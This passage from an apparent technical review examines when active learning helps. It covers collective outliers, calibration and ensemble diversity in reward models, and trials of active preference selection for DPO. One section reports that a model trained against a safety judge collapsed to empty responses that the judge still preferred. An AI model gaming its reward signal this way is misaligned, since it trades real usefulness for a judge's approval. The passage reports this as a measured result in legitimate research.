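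These groups are collective outliers. No single question about the writing on a sign looks odd, but together such questions form a separate problem that the model cannot solve. Which examples are outliers therefore depends on the model. A network that can read would learn from the questions about signs, but no network could reliably guess which of five objects on a shelf the labeller meant.

Each family of methods selects the outliers for a different reason. Uncertainty sampling keeps scoring them highly because the model never becomes confident about them. BALD scores many of them highly because the model's predictions vary between dropout passes. Core-set selection picks them because they lie far from the labelled examples, and they stay far away however many of them people label because the model never learns good features for them.

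The selections matched this account. Karamcheti and colleagues called an example impossible if its average probability $\mu_i$ was below 0.25. In the early rounds, a large proportion of the examples chosen by the active methods were impossible, and the methods moved to easier examples only as the impossible ones ran out. Random sampling chose each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

If 30% of a pool is unlearnable, 100 randomly chosen examples include about 70 that the model can learn from. An active learning method whose batches are 60% unlearnable gets only 40, so each of those must help the model 1.75 times as much as a learnable random example to match random sampling.

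### Removing half the pool

If collective outliers cause the failure, active learning should recover when they are removed. Karamcheti and colleagues multiplied $\mu_i$ by $s_i$ for every example, removed the examples with the lowest products, and reran the experiments. When they removed half of the pool, active learning reached a label efficiency of 2 to 3. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% and smallest when they removed 10%.

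This is strong evidence that the contents of the pool matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers. Only 25% to 30% of the examples were unlearnable, so removing half of the pool must have removed many others too. The product is also low for very easy examples. An example that the model never learns might have an average of 0.10 and a spread of 0.05, for a product of 0.005. One that it learns at once might have an average of 0.98 and a spread of 0.01, for a product of about 0.01. An ambiguous example with an average of 0.50 and a spread of 0.30 has a product of 0.15, so it stays. The reduced pool therefore had fewer examples at both extremes. Removing only the examples with a low average would have been a cleaner test.

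The two small datasets also complicate the diagnosis, because active learning failed on them even though their maps show fewer hard examples. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that the methods still favored the harder questions. The failure may be a milder form of the same problem, or random sampling may be hard to beat with 20 possible answers and a few thousand questions.

A real project could not have removed these examples, because drawing the map requires the correct answer to every question in the pool. A team with those answers would already have paid for all the labels that active learning was supposed to save. Karamcheti and colleagues present the removal only as an analysis tool. For practical use, they suggest redrawing the map each round from the labels collected so far and training a classifier to recognise the kinds of example the model is failing to learn. They did not test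 this, and the classifier would need some labelled outliers before it could recognise any.

### The same diagnosis on text

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, repeated the diagnosis with RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the model that did well in Ghose and Nguyen's experiments. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The pool combined 20,000 examples from each of three datasets: SNLI, which is fairly easy; WANLI; and ANLI, which its creators made difficult on purpose. Each run started with 500 labels and ended with 4,000, and they repeated each run five times.

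They then removed the quarter of the pool whose examples had the lowest product of confidence and spread. The table shows each method's difference from random sampling in percentage points, first averaged over the three datasets in the pool and then on MNLI, which was not in the pool. Discriminative active learning chooses examples that make the labelled set resemble the pool as closely as possible.

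| Method | Pool datasets, full pool | Pool datasets, reduced pool | MNLI, full pool | MNLI, reduced pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy with dropout | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| BALD | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Discriminative | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 |

The two uncertainty methods improved relative to random sampling on both tests, as the outlier explanation predicts, while the method that ignores uncertainty got worse. But on the datasets in the pool, removing the outliers only brought the uncertainty methods level with random sampling. The clearest gain, 3.6 points on MNLI, is about three times its standard error. None of these gains is close to the doubling or tripling of label efficiency on photographs.

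Snijders and colleagues also found that hard examples are not always harmful. Without active learning, they trained the model on 4,000 examples chosen by difficulty. On SNLI, the model scored 34% after training on only hard and impossible examples, no better than guessing among three answers, and 86% after training on easy and medium ones. On ANLI, however, it scored 39.1% after training on medium and hard examples and 36.9% after training on easy and medium ones. Many of the impossible examples from SNLI and WANLI had wrong labels or no clear answer. Those from ANLI more often had correct labels but required skills such as working out someone's age from a date of birth.

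A filter that drops every example that is impossible for the model would therefore discard some that a better model could use. It could also hide some of the benefit of uncertainty sampling. With the full pool, entropy with dropout scored 1.7 points lower than random sampling on the easiest test examples, but 2.9 points higher on hard ones and 3.5 points higher on impossible ones. As on Waterbirds, which method appears better depends partly on the test set.

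### A well-calibrated reward model

Gleave and Irving studied preference pairs, where the problem was unreliable uncertainty estimates. Their data were 92,858 human comparisons between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They started from a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network on the comparisons.

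To estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement, as BALD does, they trained an ensemble of models. Each model had its own random last layer and trained on its own random half of the data, with each example counted twice.

For each new label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the answer to the one with the highest score. This continued up to 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared three ways of scoring with random sampling:

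- Uncertainty sampling chose the pair whose predicted preference was closest to even.
- The variance method chose the pair on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most.
- Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and chose the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward.

Across five random seeds, none of the active learning methods significantly beat random sampling on other Reddit posts or on summaries of news articles. The methods chose each example to label from a fresh random set of candidates, which makes it hard for a batch to fill up with near-copies, so redundancy is unlikely to be the main reason for this result.

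A small advantage would have been difficult to detect, though. Even after training on the full dataset, a model of this size agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time, with a margin of error of three points. Guessing gives 50%, so training on all the comparisons improved agreement by only about twelve points.

Poor calibration doesn't explain the result. When the model gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, that summary won about 70% of the time.

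### Two pairs at 50%

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Among all the pairs where a calibrated model gives the first summary a 50% chance of winning, the first summary wins half the time. A model that gives 50% for every pair would pass this test if the summaries appear in random order, even though it has learned nothing. Similarly, a language model that ignores the context and predicts each word at its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*).

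In an invented example, a model predicts a 50% preference for each of two pairs of summaries. The ambiguous pair has two good summaries of a familiar kind of post, and labellers split evenly between them. The unfamiliar pair summarises a post about a subject missing from the training data. Nine in ten labellers would prefer the same summary, but the model has no basis for predicting which.

Suppose the pool has 100 pairs of each kind, and the better summary comes first in half of the unfamiliar ones. The first summary then wins half the time overall, so 50% is a calibrated prediction for all 200. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes, so uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair.

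Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a calibrated model's average prediction entropy is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Here, the true preferences have an entropy of 0.69 for the ambiguous pairs and 0.33 for the unfamiliar ones, which averages to 0.51. The remaining 0.18 of the average prediction entropy is uncertainty the model could still reduce by learning, and all of it comes from the unfamiliar pairs. Calibration guarantees that the total is right but doesn't determine how it divides between the pairs.

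An ensemble is supposed to supply the missing information. The table gives the predictions of two-member ensembles and the resulting BALD scores.

| Pair | Diverse members | BALD | Similar members | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.010 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.005 |

The members of the diverse ensemble make different guesses about the unfamiliar subject, and one label can give strong evidence about which guess is right. If both guesses were equally plausible beforehand, a label favouring the first summary would raise the predicted preference from 0.50 to 0.82. The members of the similar ensemble hardly differ on either pair, so small chance variation in training determines the ranking. In this example, this variation puts the ambiguous pair first, which would waste the label.

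Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because it favoured ambiguous pairs. In their data, labeller disagreement varies greatly from pair to pair and is often large enough to mask the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Ambiguous pairs would not explain why the variance method also failed, unless their ensemble was closer to the right-hand side of the table.

### What calibration can and cannot fix

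Better calibration does not necessarily improve uncertainty sampling, which uses only the order of the uncertainty scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs with probabilities closest to 50% are those with the smallest difference in reward. The most common way to recalibrate a model divides all its outputs by the same constant, which scales every difference by the same factor. This changes the probabilities but not their order, so uncertainty sampling would select the same pairs to label.

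Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, build calibration into the acquisition function instead. Write $h(x)$ for the model's vector of class probabilities. For an unlabelled example $x$, their method looks up the labelled examples $x_i$ that received similar predictions and averages their labels, with weights $k$ that are larger for more similar predictions:

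$$\text{calibration error}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\sum_i k\big(h(x), h(x_i)\big)\, y_i}{\sum_i k\big(h(x), h(x_i)\big)} - h(x) \right\rVert$$

The method first selects the examples with the largest error and uses least confidence to break ties. As the model's calibration improves, the errors become more alike, so more of the selections depend on least confidence.

Bui and colleagues tested it on image classification networks without self-supervised pretraining. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten seeds. The figures in brackets are the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

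| Dataset | Random sampling | Least confidence | Calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93.2 (0.06) | 95.5 (0.03) | 95.9 (0.03) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.6 (0.10) | 89.5 (0.09) | 90.1 (0.08) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.9 (0.20) | 79.6 (0.19) | 81.9 (0.17) |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8 (0.29) | 66.1 (0.28) | 67.0 (0.26) |

The calibrated method was the most accurate on all four datasets, although BADGE tied with it on CIFAR-10. Ordinary least confidence also beat random sampling by about two points on every dataset, even CIFAR-10, where the network's confidence was off by 28 percentage points on average. Gleave and Irving's reward models were far better calibrated but gained nothing from active learning. Good calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for active learning to work.

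Bui and colleagues also deliberately miscalibrated one network, and least-confidence sampling then did worse than their method. But they did this by multiplying each example's outputs by a different random number, which scrambles the ranking of the examples as well as their probabilities. The experiment shows that a bad ranking does harm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of poor calibration.

Their method would not distinguish the two pairs above either. To estimate calibration error, it uses nothing about an example except the model's prediction, so two pairs at 50% always get the same score.

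### A test with a simulated labeller

The variance method may have failed because its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were poor, because the acquisition function made bad use of good estimates, or because all comparisons were about equally informative. Human labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a single vote on a pair does not show how evenly people would split on it.

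Gleave and Irving therefore replaced the people with a model. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and used its predictions as the true preferences. If it gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, the simulated label favoured that summary 70% of the time. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of pairs with simulated labels. Since they knew the true probability $q$ for every pair, they could measure how far the ensemble's prediction $p$ was from it, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

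$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero when $p = q$, even for a pair on which labellers split evenly, so it measures only what the ensemble has failed to learn. If the ensemble's variance estimates epistemic uncertainty well, the pairs with the most variance should also have the largest errors. Gleave and Irving tested this with the rank correlation between variance and error, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

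The correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the highest in any of the experiments. At 0.36, variance explains about 13% of the differences in error. Larger models did somewhat better. Giving each member different data made no significant difference.

The variance method's failure is unsurprising with a signal this weak. However, the simulated labeller was itself a reward model of modest accuracy, so its preferences might be easier or harder for an ensemble to learn than human ones. The test also cannot rule out that the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving suggest measuring how much any method could gain by repeatedly choosing the comparison that most improves accuracy on held-out data, but they did not run this experiment.

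### Ensembles from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving conjecture that their ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had earlier trained ensembles of reward models from random weights, on games and simulated robots. They used ensemble variance to choose comparisons, which helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the ensemble members close to one another.

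Gleave and Irving had no separately pretrained models to check this with. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on pairs like those in the training data.

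The reward models differed more on new text. After reinforcement learning had changed the language model's summaries, reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less about their ranking than reward models from the same run did. When one reward model chose the best of several responses, others from the same run also overrated its choice, while those from different runs gave it significantly lower scores. Fine-tuning with a new seed therefore preserves many of the errors from pretraining, as the conjecture predicts.

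Separate pretraining did not remove all the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model to score well on an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. All five reward models overrated lists, so their disagreement did not reveal the error. An active learning method based on the same ensemble would have had no basis for selecting the lists for human labeling.

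Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how quickly diversity disappears. They trained small language models in two ways, either entirely separately or with a shared first part of training, after which the copies continued on the same data in different orders. They measured diversity by how much the loss falls when the members' predictions are pooled. If the copies share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the fraction of diversity lost is roughly

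$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the diversity of independent models, and copies that separate after 90% of training lose about 82%. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces diversity further. Pairs that separated after 62.5% of training and then trained only a small set of added weights had between a quarter and half the diversity of pairs that kept training all their weights. By the formula, that is between 8% and 15% of the diversity of independent models.

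These figures come from predicting the next piece of text, and fine-tuning on a few thousand preference pairs may behave differently. Still, the reward models in a typical ensemble split only after pretraining is complete, later than any of the branches in this experiment. Newer preference methods such as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) share even more between ensemble members by training small reward networks on the features of a single frozen model.

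It may be possible to get diversity with less compute than pretraining several models takes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that when several small output networks on one language model had identical settings, their predictions converged and their disagreement became a weaker signal of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks with different settings gave a better signal than fifteen with identical settings. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that simply rewarding disagreement during training does not work, because the members then disagreed more mainly as a result of each becoming less accurate.

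Scale may help ensembles whose members are truly independent. Their disagreement shrinks as models grow, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the members' shared errors shrink faster, so disagreement reveals a growing fraction of the gaps in the models' knowledge. In the larger public models they tested, disagreement also indicated these gaps better than a single model's entropy did.

### Whether better epistemic estimates would help

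Gleave and Irving's diagnosis implies that a method with good estimates of epistemic uncertainty should beat one that uses total uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested this with many ways of estimating uncertainty, and their results mostly contradict it. They ran active learning ten times on each of two tabular datasets and five times on CIFAR-10. Every run started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 per round.

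On the tabular data, total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty, and most of the methods failed to beat an ordinary network with random sampling. The best uncertainty methods only recalibrate a single network and cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. Even they did not beat the ordinary network with margin sampling. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are still useful.

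On CIFAR-10, ensemble-based selection clearly beat margin sampling with a single network, but mostly because ensembles are more accurate predictors. Ensembles trained on randomly selected examples already matched the single network with margin sampling, so a fair test of ensemble-based selection has to compare it with random selection using the same ensemble. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, although the gap was smaller.

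These results do not refute the diagnosis for preference pairs. Almost everyone agrees on what a CIFAR-10 photograph shows, so little of the uncertainty about it is aleatoric, and choosing by total uncertainty wastes few labels. With pairs of summaries, a prediction near 50% often means that people disagree about which is better. Hofman and colleagues also point out that a method can only be as good as its estimates, so epistemic uncertainty may have lost because the available methods measure it badly. To settle the matter for reward models, researchers would need to let an ensemble of separately pretrained models choose its own comparisons, then measure it against the same ensemble trained on random comparisons.

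## Trials in preference learning for language models

Later trials of active learning on preference pairs have shown both clear gains and clear losses relative to random sampling. Two trials from 2024 needed roughly a third fewer labels. In one 2026 trial, a selection rule from 2024 did worse than random sampling whenever a GPT-5 model gave the labels. In another, 10,000 well-chosen pairs trained a model better than 60,000 random ones. People gave the labels in only one of the four trials.

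### Spreading comparisons across posts

The trial with human labels used the same Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving, who had found no benefit from choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) attribute that result partly to redundancy. The comparisons in the pool cover only about 14,000 posts, so each post appears six or seven times on average. When BALD chose the batches, about 30% of the comparisons in a batch used a post already in that batch.

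Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the BALD score:

$$\text{score}(x,y_1,y_2) = \text{BALD}(x,y_1,y_2) + \lambda\Big(\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big)$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the post's feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, and $n(x)$ is the number of posts the algorithm has already chosen within a distance of $D(x)/2$ from the post. $d$ is the length of the feature vector, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows about as slowly as a logarithm. The term is largest for posts in sparse regions from which the algorithm has chosen few posts. After each choice the algorithm updates the counts, which lowers the scores of similar posts before the next choice. The BALD scores stay fixed until people have labelled the whole batch.

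Melo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on frozen features from a language model with 7 billion parameters for the BALD part of BAL-PM. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to predict human preferences equally well on other Reddit posts, a label efficiency of about 1.5. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer, an efficiency of about 3.1. BALD alone beat random sampling on the news articles but not on the Reddit posts.

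Part of BAL-PM's saving probably comes from covering more posts, which requires no uncertainty estimate, although Melo and colleagues report that both terms of the score contributed. Redundancy also explains their BALD results better than it explains those of Gleave and Irving, whose way of drawing candidates allowed little redundancy.

Reward models became much more accurate with features from models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, but BAL-PM still saved 31% to 32% of the labels on Reddit. The saving did not shrink as the pretrained model grew, which is evidence against the idea that larger models leave less to gain from selection.

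These savings come from a flat part of the learning curve, though, where a small improvement is equivalent to the effect of thousands of labels. On Reddit, the average loss fell only from about 0.63 to 0.61 during the run, and guessing would give a loss of 0.69. Melo and colleagues also did not use the reward model to train a language model, so they do not show whether its better predictions lead to better responses.

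### Choosing pairs the model is confident about

DPO has no separate reward model, but the quantity $s(x,y)$ in its loss works as one. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used it to choose preference pairs in four steps:

1. Draw a large set of prompts at random, have the current model write eight responses to each, and average $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over them. This estimates the entropy of the model's responses. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
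2. Have the model write two responses to each remaining prompt, and keep the 128 pairs with the largest gap $|s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)|$.
3. Ask the labeller, in this case GPT-4, which response in each pair is better.
4. Reset the model to its starting weights, train it with DPO on all the labels so far, and return to step 1.

Step 2 keeps the pairs with the largest gap, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Muldrew and colleagues justify this by the size of DPO's update from a labelled pair, which is proportional to $\sigma\big(s(x,y_l) - s(x,y_w)\big)$, so the model learns most from pairs it ranked confidently but wrongly. With a gap of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the label contradicts the model's ranking and 0.12 if it matches. With no gap, the weight is 0.5 for either label.

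Whether large gaps produce larger updates on average depends on how often the model is right. If the gap is $g$ and the label agrees with the model with probability $q$, the average weight is

$$q\,\sigma(-g) + (1-q)\,\sigma(g) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\big(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The average weight exceeds one half only if $q$ is below one half, meaning the model is wrong about most of the selected pairs. With a gap of 2, the average weight is 0.42 if the model is right 60% of the time, and 0.21 if it is well calibrated and so right 88% of the time. The argument is therefore weak once the model has learned something about the labeller's preferences. Large gaps could also help because the model may learn more per update from responses that differ more.

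Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two language models with about 800 million parameters. One model completed film reviews, with the aim of making them positive, and the other summarised Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, averaged over nine runs. Its film reviews were compared with those from the model before training, and its Reddit summaries with summaries written by people.

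| Task and labels | Random sampling | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Film reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The gap rule had no effect on the first batch. Before any training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so $s$ is zero for every response and all the gaps are equal, which is an extreme form of cold start. The rule helped in later batches. On film reviews, the combined rule matched random sampling's final result with about 480 labels instead of 768, a label efficiency of 1.6. The gap rule alone had an efficiency of about 1.3, and entropy alone was hardly better than random sampling.

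Muldrew and colleagues also found that the gap rule did select many pairs on which the model was confident and wrong, while random batches were spread fairly evenly across confidence levels. But the gap rule's lead on film reviews shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768.

### The same rule on newer models

Oh and colleagues tried the combination of entropy and gap on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, all newer models. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses as it trains and learns from labels on them. Unlike Muldrew and colleagues, they did not reset the model between batches, and they trained only a small set of added weights.

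The prompts came from three sets of 10,000 examples. Two were conversations that test whether a model is harmless or helpful, and the third was UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions. All the labels came from six models. Three were reward models: the small DeBERTa, the stronger Skywork and the safety-oriented Beaver. The others were GPT-5 and its smaller versions, mini and nano.

Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random selection in 27 combinations of prompts, model and judge, with three runs each. The next table shows the six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. It gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting version, according to the judge that supplied the labels.

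| Prompts | Model | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |

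Random selection did better in all six comparisons. With three runs each, chance could explain the differences on Llama and Gemma, but it is unlikely to explain the others. A win rate of 49.0% means that GPT-5 rated the trained model's responses slightly below those of the model before training, so training on the actively selected pairs brought no improvement by GPT-5's ratings.

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. Active selection led by more than three points in only five, and in each of those the models trained on randomly selected data showed a large average loss of general ability.

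Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little after pretraining because a model's own responses are already informative enough when drawn at random. This would explain why active selection does no better than random selection, but not why it does worse. On the harmlessness prompts, Qwen3-1.7B clearly had a lot to learn, because random selection raised its win rate to 85%. Active selection raised it to only 66% with the same number of labels, so the pairs it selected must have been worse training data.

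Response length is one possible reason. The entropy and the gap both add up over the words of a response, so they tend to be larger for long ones. The rule may have been picking prompts that invite long answers rather than those from which the model had most to learn. Neither trial reports a test of this.

It is also unclear why the rule helped Muldrew and colleagues. Their models were smaller and older, they collected at most 768 labels, and they retrained from the start after every batch. The shrinking lead on film reviews suggests that the number of labels may have mattered, but nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

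Active selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time matters less when labels are expensive, but it is hard to justify for a small gain when a reward model supplies labels almost for free.

### Whether active selection prevents collapse

Training against a judge can destroy a model's general abilities while its win rate rises. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, which used Gemma-2B and the safety-oriented judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, and therefore harmless, and the judge still preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

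To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues measured how training changed each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They found that active selection helped most in settings prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained on the harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge, for instance, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection but stayed level with active selection.

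The results on the other prompts do not support a general benefit. The table gives the number of combinations in which average accuracy fell by more than nine points.

| Prompts | Combinations tested | Collapse with random selection | Collapse with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback | 9 | 3 | 3 |

On UltraFeedback, active and random selection collapsed equally often. When Llama-3.2-3B trained on Skywork's labels, its accuracy fell 10.4 points with random selection and 0.7 with active selection. With DeBERTa's labels, its accuracy fell 9.4 points with active selection and rose 1.1 with random selection.

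In all nine cases, the spread of the results fits a pattern in which one of three runs lost between 24 and 33 points and the other two changed much less. If so, 6 of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and 3 of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Active selection would appear to protect against collapse if judged by the harmlessness results alone. A few collapsed runs also explain active selection's largest leads in win rate.

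### Pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a much more favourable result with a different supply of responses. Instead of using the model in training, its pipeline has 30 open models write one response each to every prompt. They range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. The pipeline then works through the prompts in batches of 64:

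1. Predict the reward of each response with an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features. The average of their predictions is the reward estimate $r$, and their standard deviation $\sigma_r$ measures the uncertainty.
2. Choose two of the 30 responses for each prompt.
3. Have a large language model, Qwen3-235B, score both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow the instructions. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
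4. Train the ensemble on the labels collected so far, and go on to the next batch.

The algorithm chooses which responses to compare but not which prompts to use. The ensemble's frozen features come from a 4-billion-parameter reward model, so they are already good for predicting preferences. This avoids much of the cold start that Muldrew and colleagues faced.

Three of the methods for step 2 come from research on duelling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options through repeated comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible sets of rewards from the ensemble's estimates and picks the best response under each. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the response against which that chance is lowest. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024)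 had already adapted double Thompson sampling to collect comparisons for reward models.

Two new methods look for a large difference in quality instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling picks the best response under one draw and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions:

$$\big(r_j + \beta\sigma_j\big) - \big(r_k - \beta\sigma_k\big)$$

where $r_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the estimated reward and uncertainty of response $j$, and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism.

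An invented example with four responses shows how differently these methods choose.

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With $\beta = 1$, InfoMax compares B with D, because D could be better or much worse. MaxMinLCB compares the two strongest responses, A and B, and double Thompson sampling most often does the same. DeltaUCB compares A with C, the clearest contrast, and double reversed Thompson sampling usually does too.

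To compare the methods, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and a separate reward model on each set of about 60,000 pairs. The DPO column in the table gives the average gain in points on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The judged gap is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, each scored on a scale from 1 to 5.

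| Choice of pair | Judged gap | Gain after DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model and small one | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

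After DPO, all three bandit methods did worse than random pairs, and both gap methods did far better. Much of the gap methods' gain came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of general response quality. Without it, double reversed Thompson sampling still gained 8.3 points on average and DeltaUCB 6.7, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. However, DeltaUCB was slightly behind random pairs at following instructions.

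Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, both bandit methods, largely succeeded in their intended task of finding the strongest responses in the pool, with average scores above 4.5 for both preferred and rejected responses. But when both responses in a pair are good, the model learns little from DPO about what to avoid, and the label is more likely to reflect noise in the judge's scores.

The gap methods did better with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random sampling did with 60,000, a label efficiency of at least 6. For reward models, they needed about 40,000 labels to match 60,000 random ones, a label efficiency of about 1.5, which is the same as BAL-PM's on Reddit.

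### Reward models need different pairs

The methods ranked in a different order when their pairs were used to train reward models. InfoMax, which tied for last place after DPO, was slightly better than random pairs. The best source of pairs for DPO was by far the worst for reward models. A reward model has to rank responses of similar quality from many sources, so it probably needs more variety than DPO does.

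The gap methods' advantage for reward models is also less certain than it looks in the table. For each method that used the ensemble, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on the evaluation benchmarks. Random pairs needed no ensemble, so they got no such tuning. Over five random seeds, the two gap methods gained an average of 11.4 and 10.1 points after DPO, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. On the reward-model benchmark, they gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost the same as the 27.8 from random pairs. The bandit methods received the same tuning as the gap methods, so too little tuning does not explain why they lost after DPO.

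The gap methods also beat random pairs on three further collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, gaining 8.8 to 11.4 points after DPO, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 for random pairs. For reward models, the lead was smaller, and on the largest collection one of the gap methods fell slightly behind random pairs.

### How much the labels contribute

All these gains are open to question, because a rule that needs no labels and no active learning matched or beat every method that used them after DPO. The rule, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, is in the last row of the table. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

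A large part of the gap methods' benefit after DPO may come from constructing training pairs with a clear contrast rather than from new information in the labels. Active learning usually looks for examples whose labels are hard to predict, whereas the gap methods tend to choose pairs whose labels the ensemble can already predict fairly well. To measure what the labels add, one could train on the same pairs but replace the judge's preference with the ensemble's prediction.

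The fixed Qwen rule produced a poor reward model, perhaps because every pair came from the same two models. It also depends on the larger model being reliably better, which may not hold in specialised fields where both models lack knowledge.

The choice of loss function also affects how much selection can help. The researchers repeated the comparison with two alternatives to DPO. IPO trains the model to beat a fixed model as often as possible, and SimPO drops the reference copy and adjusts for response length. The table gives average gains on the same four benchmarks.

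| Loss | Random pairs | Double reversed Thompson sampling | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
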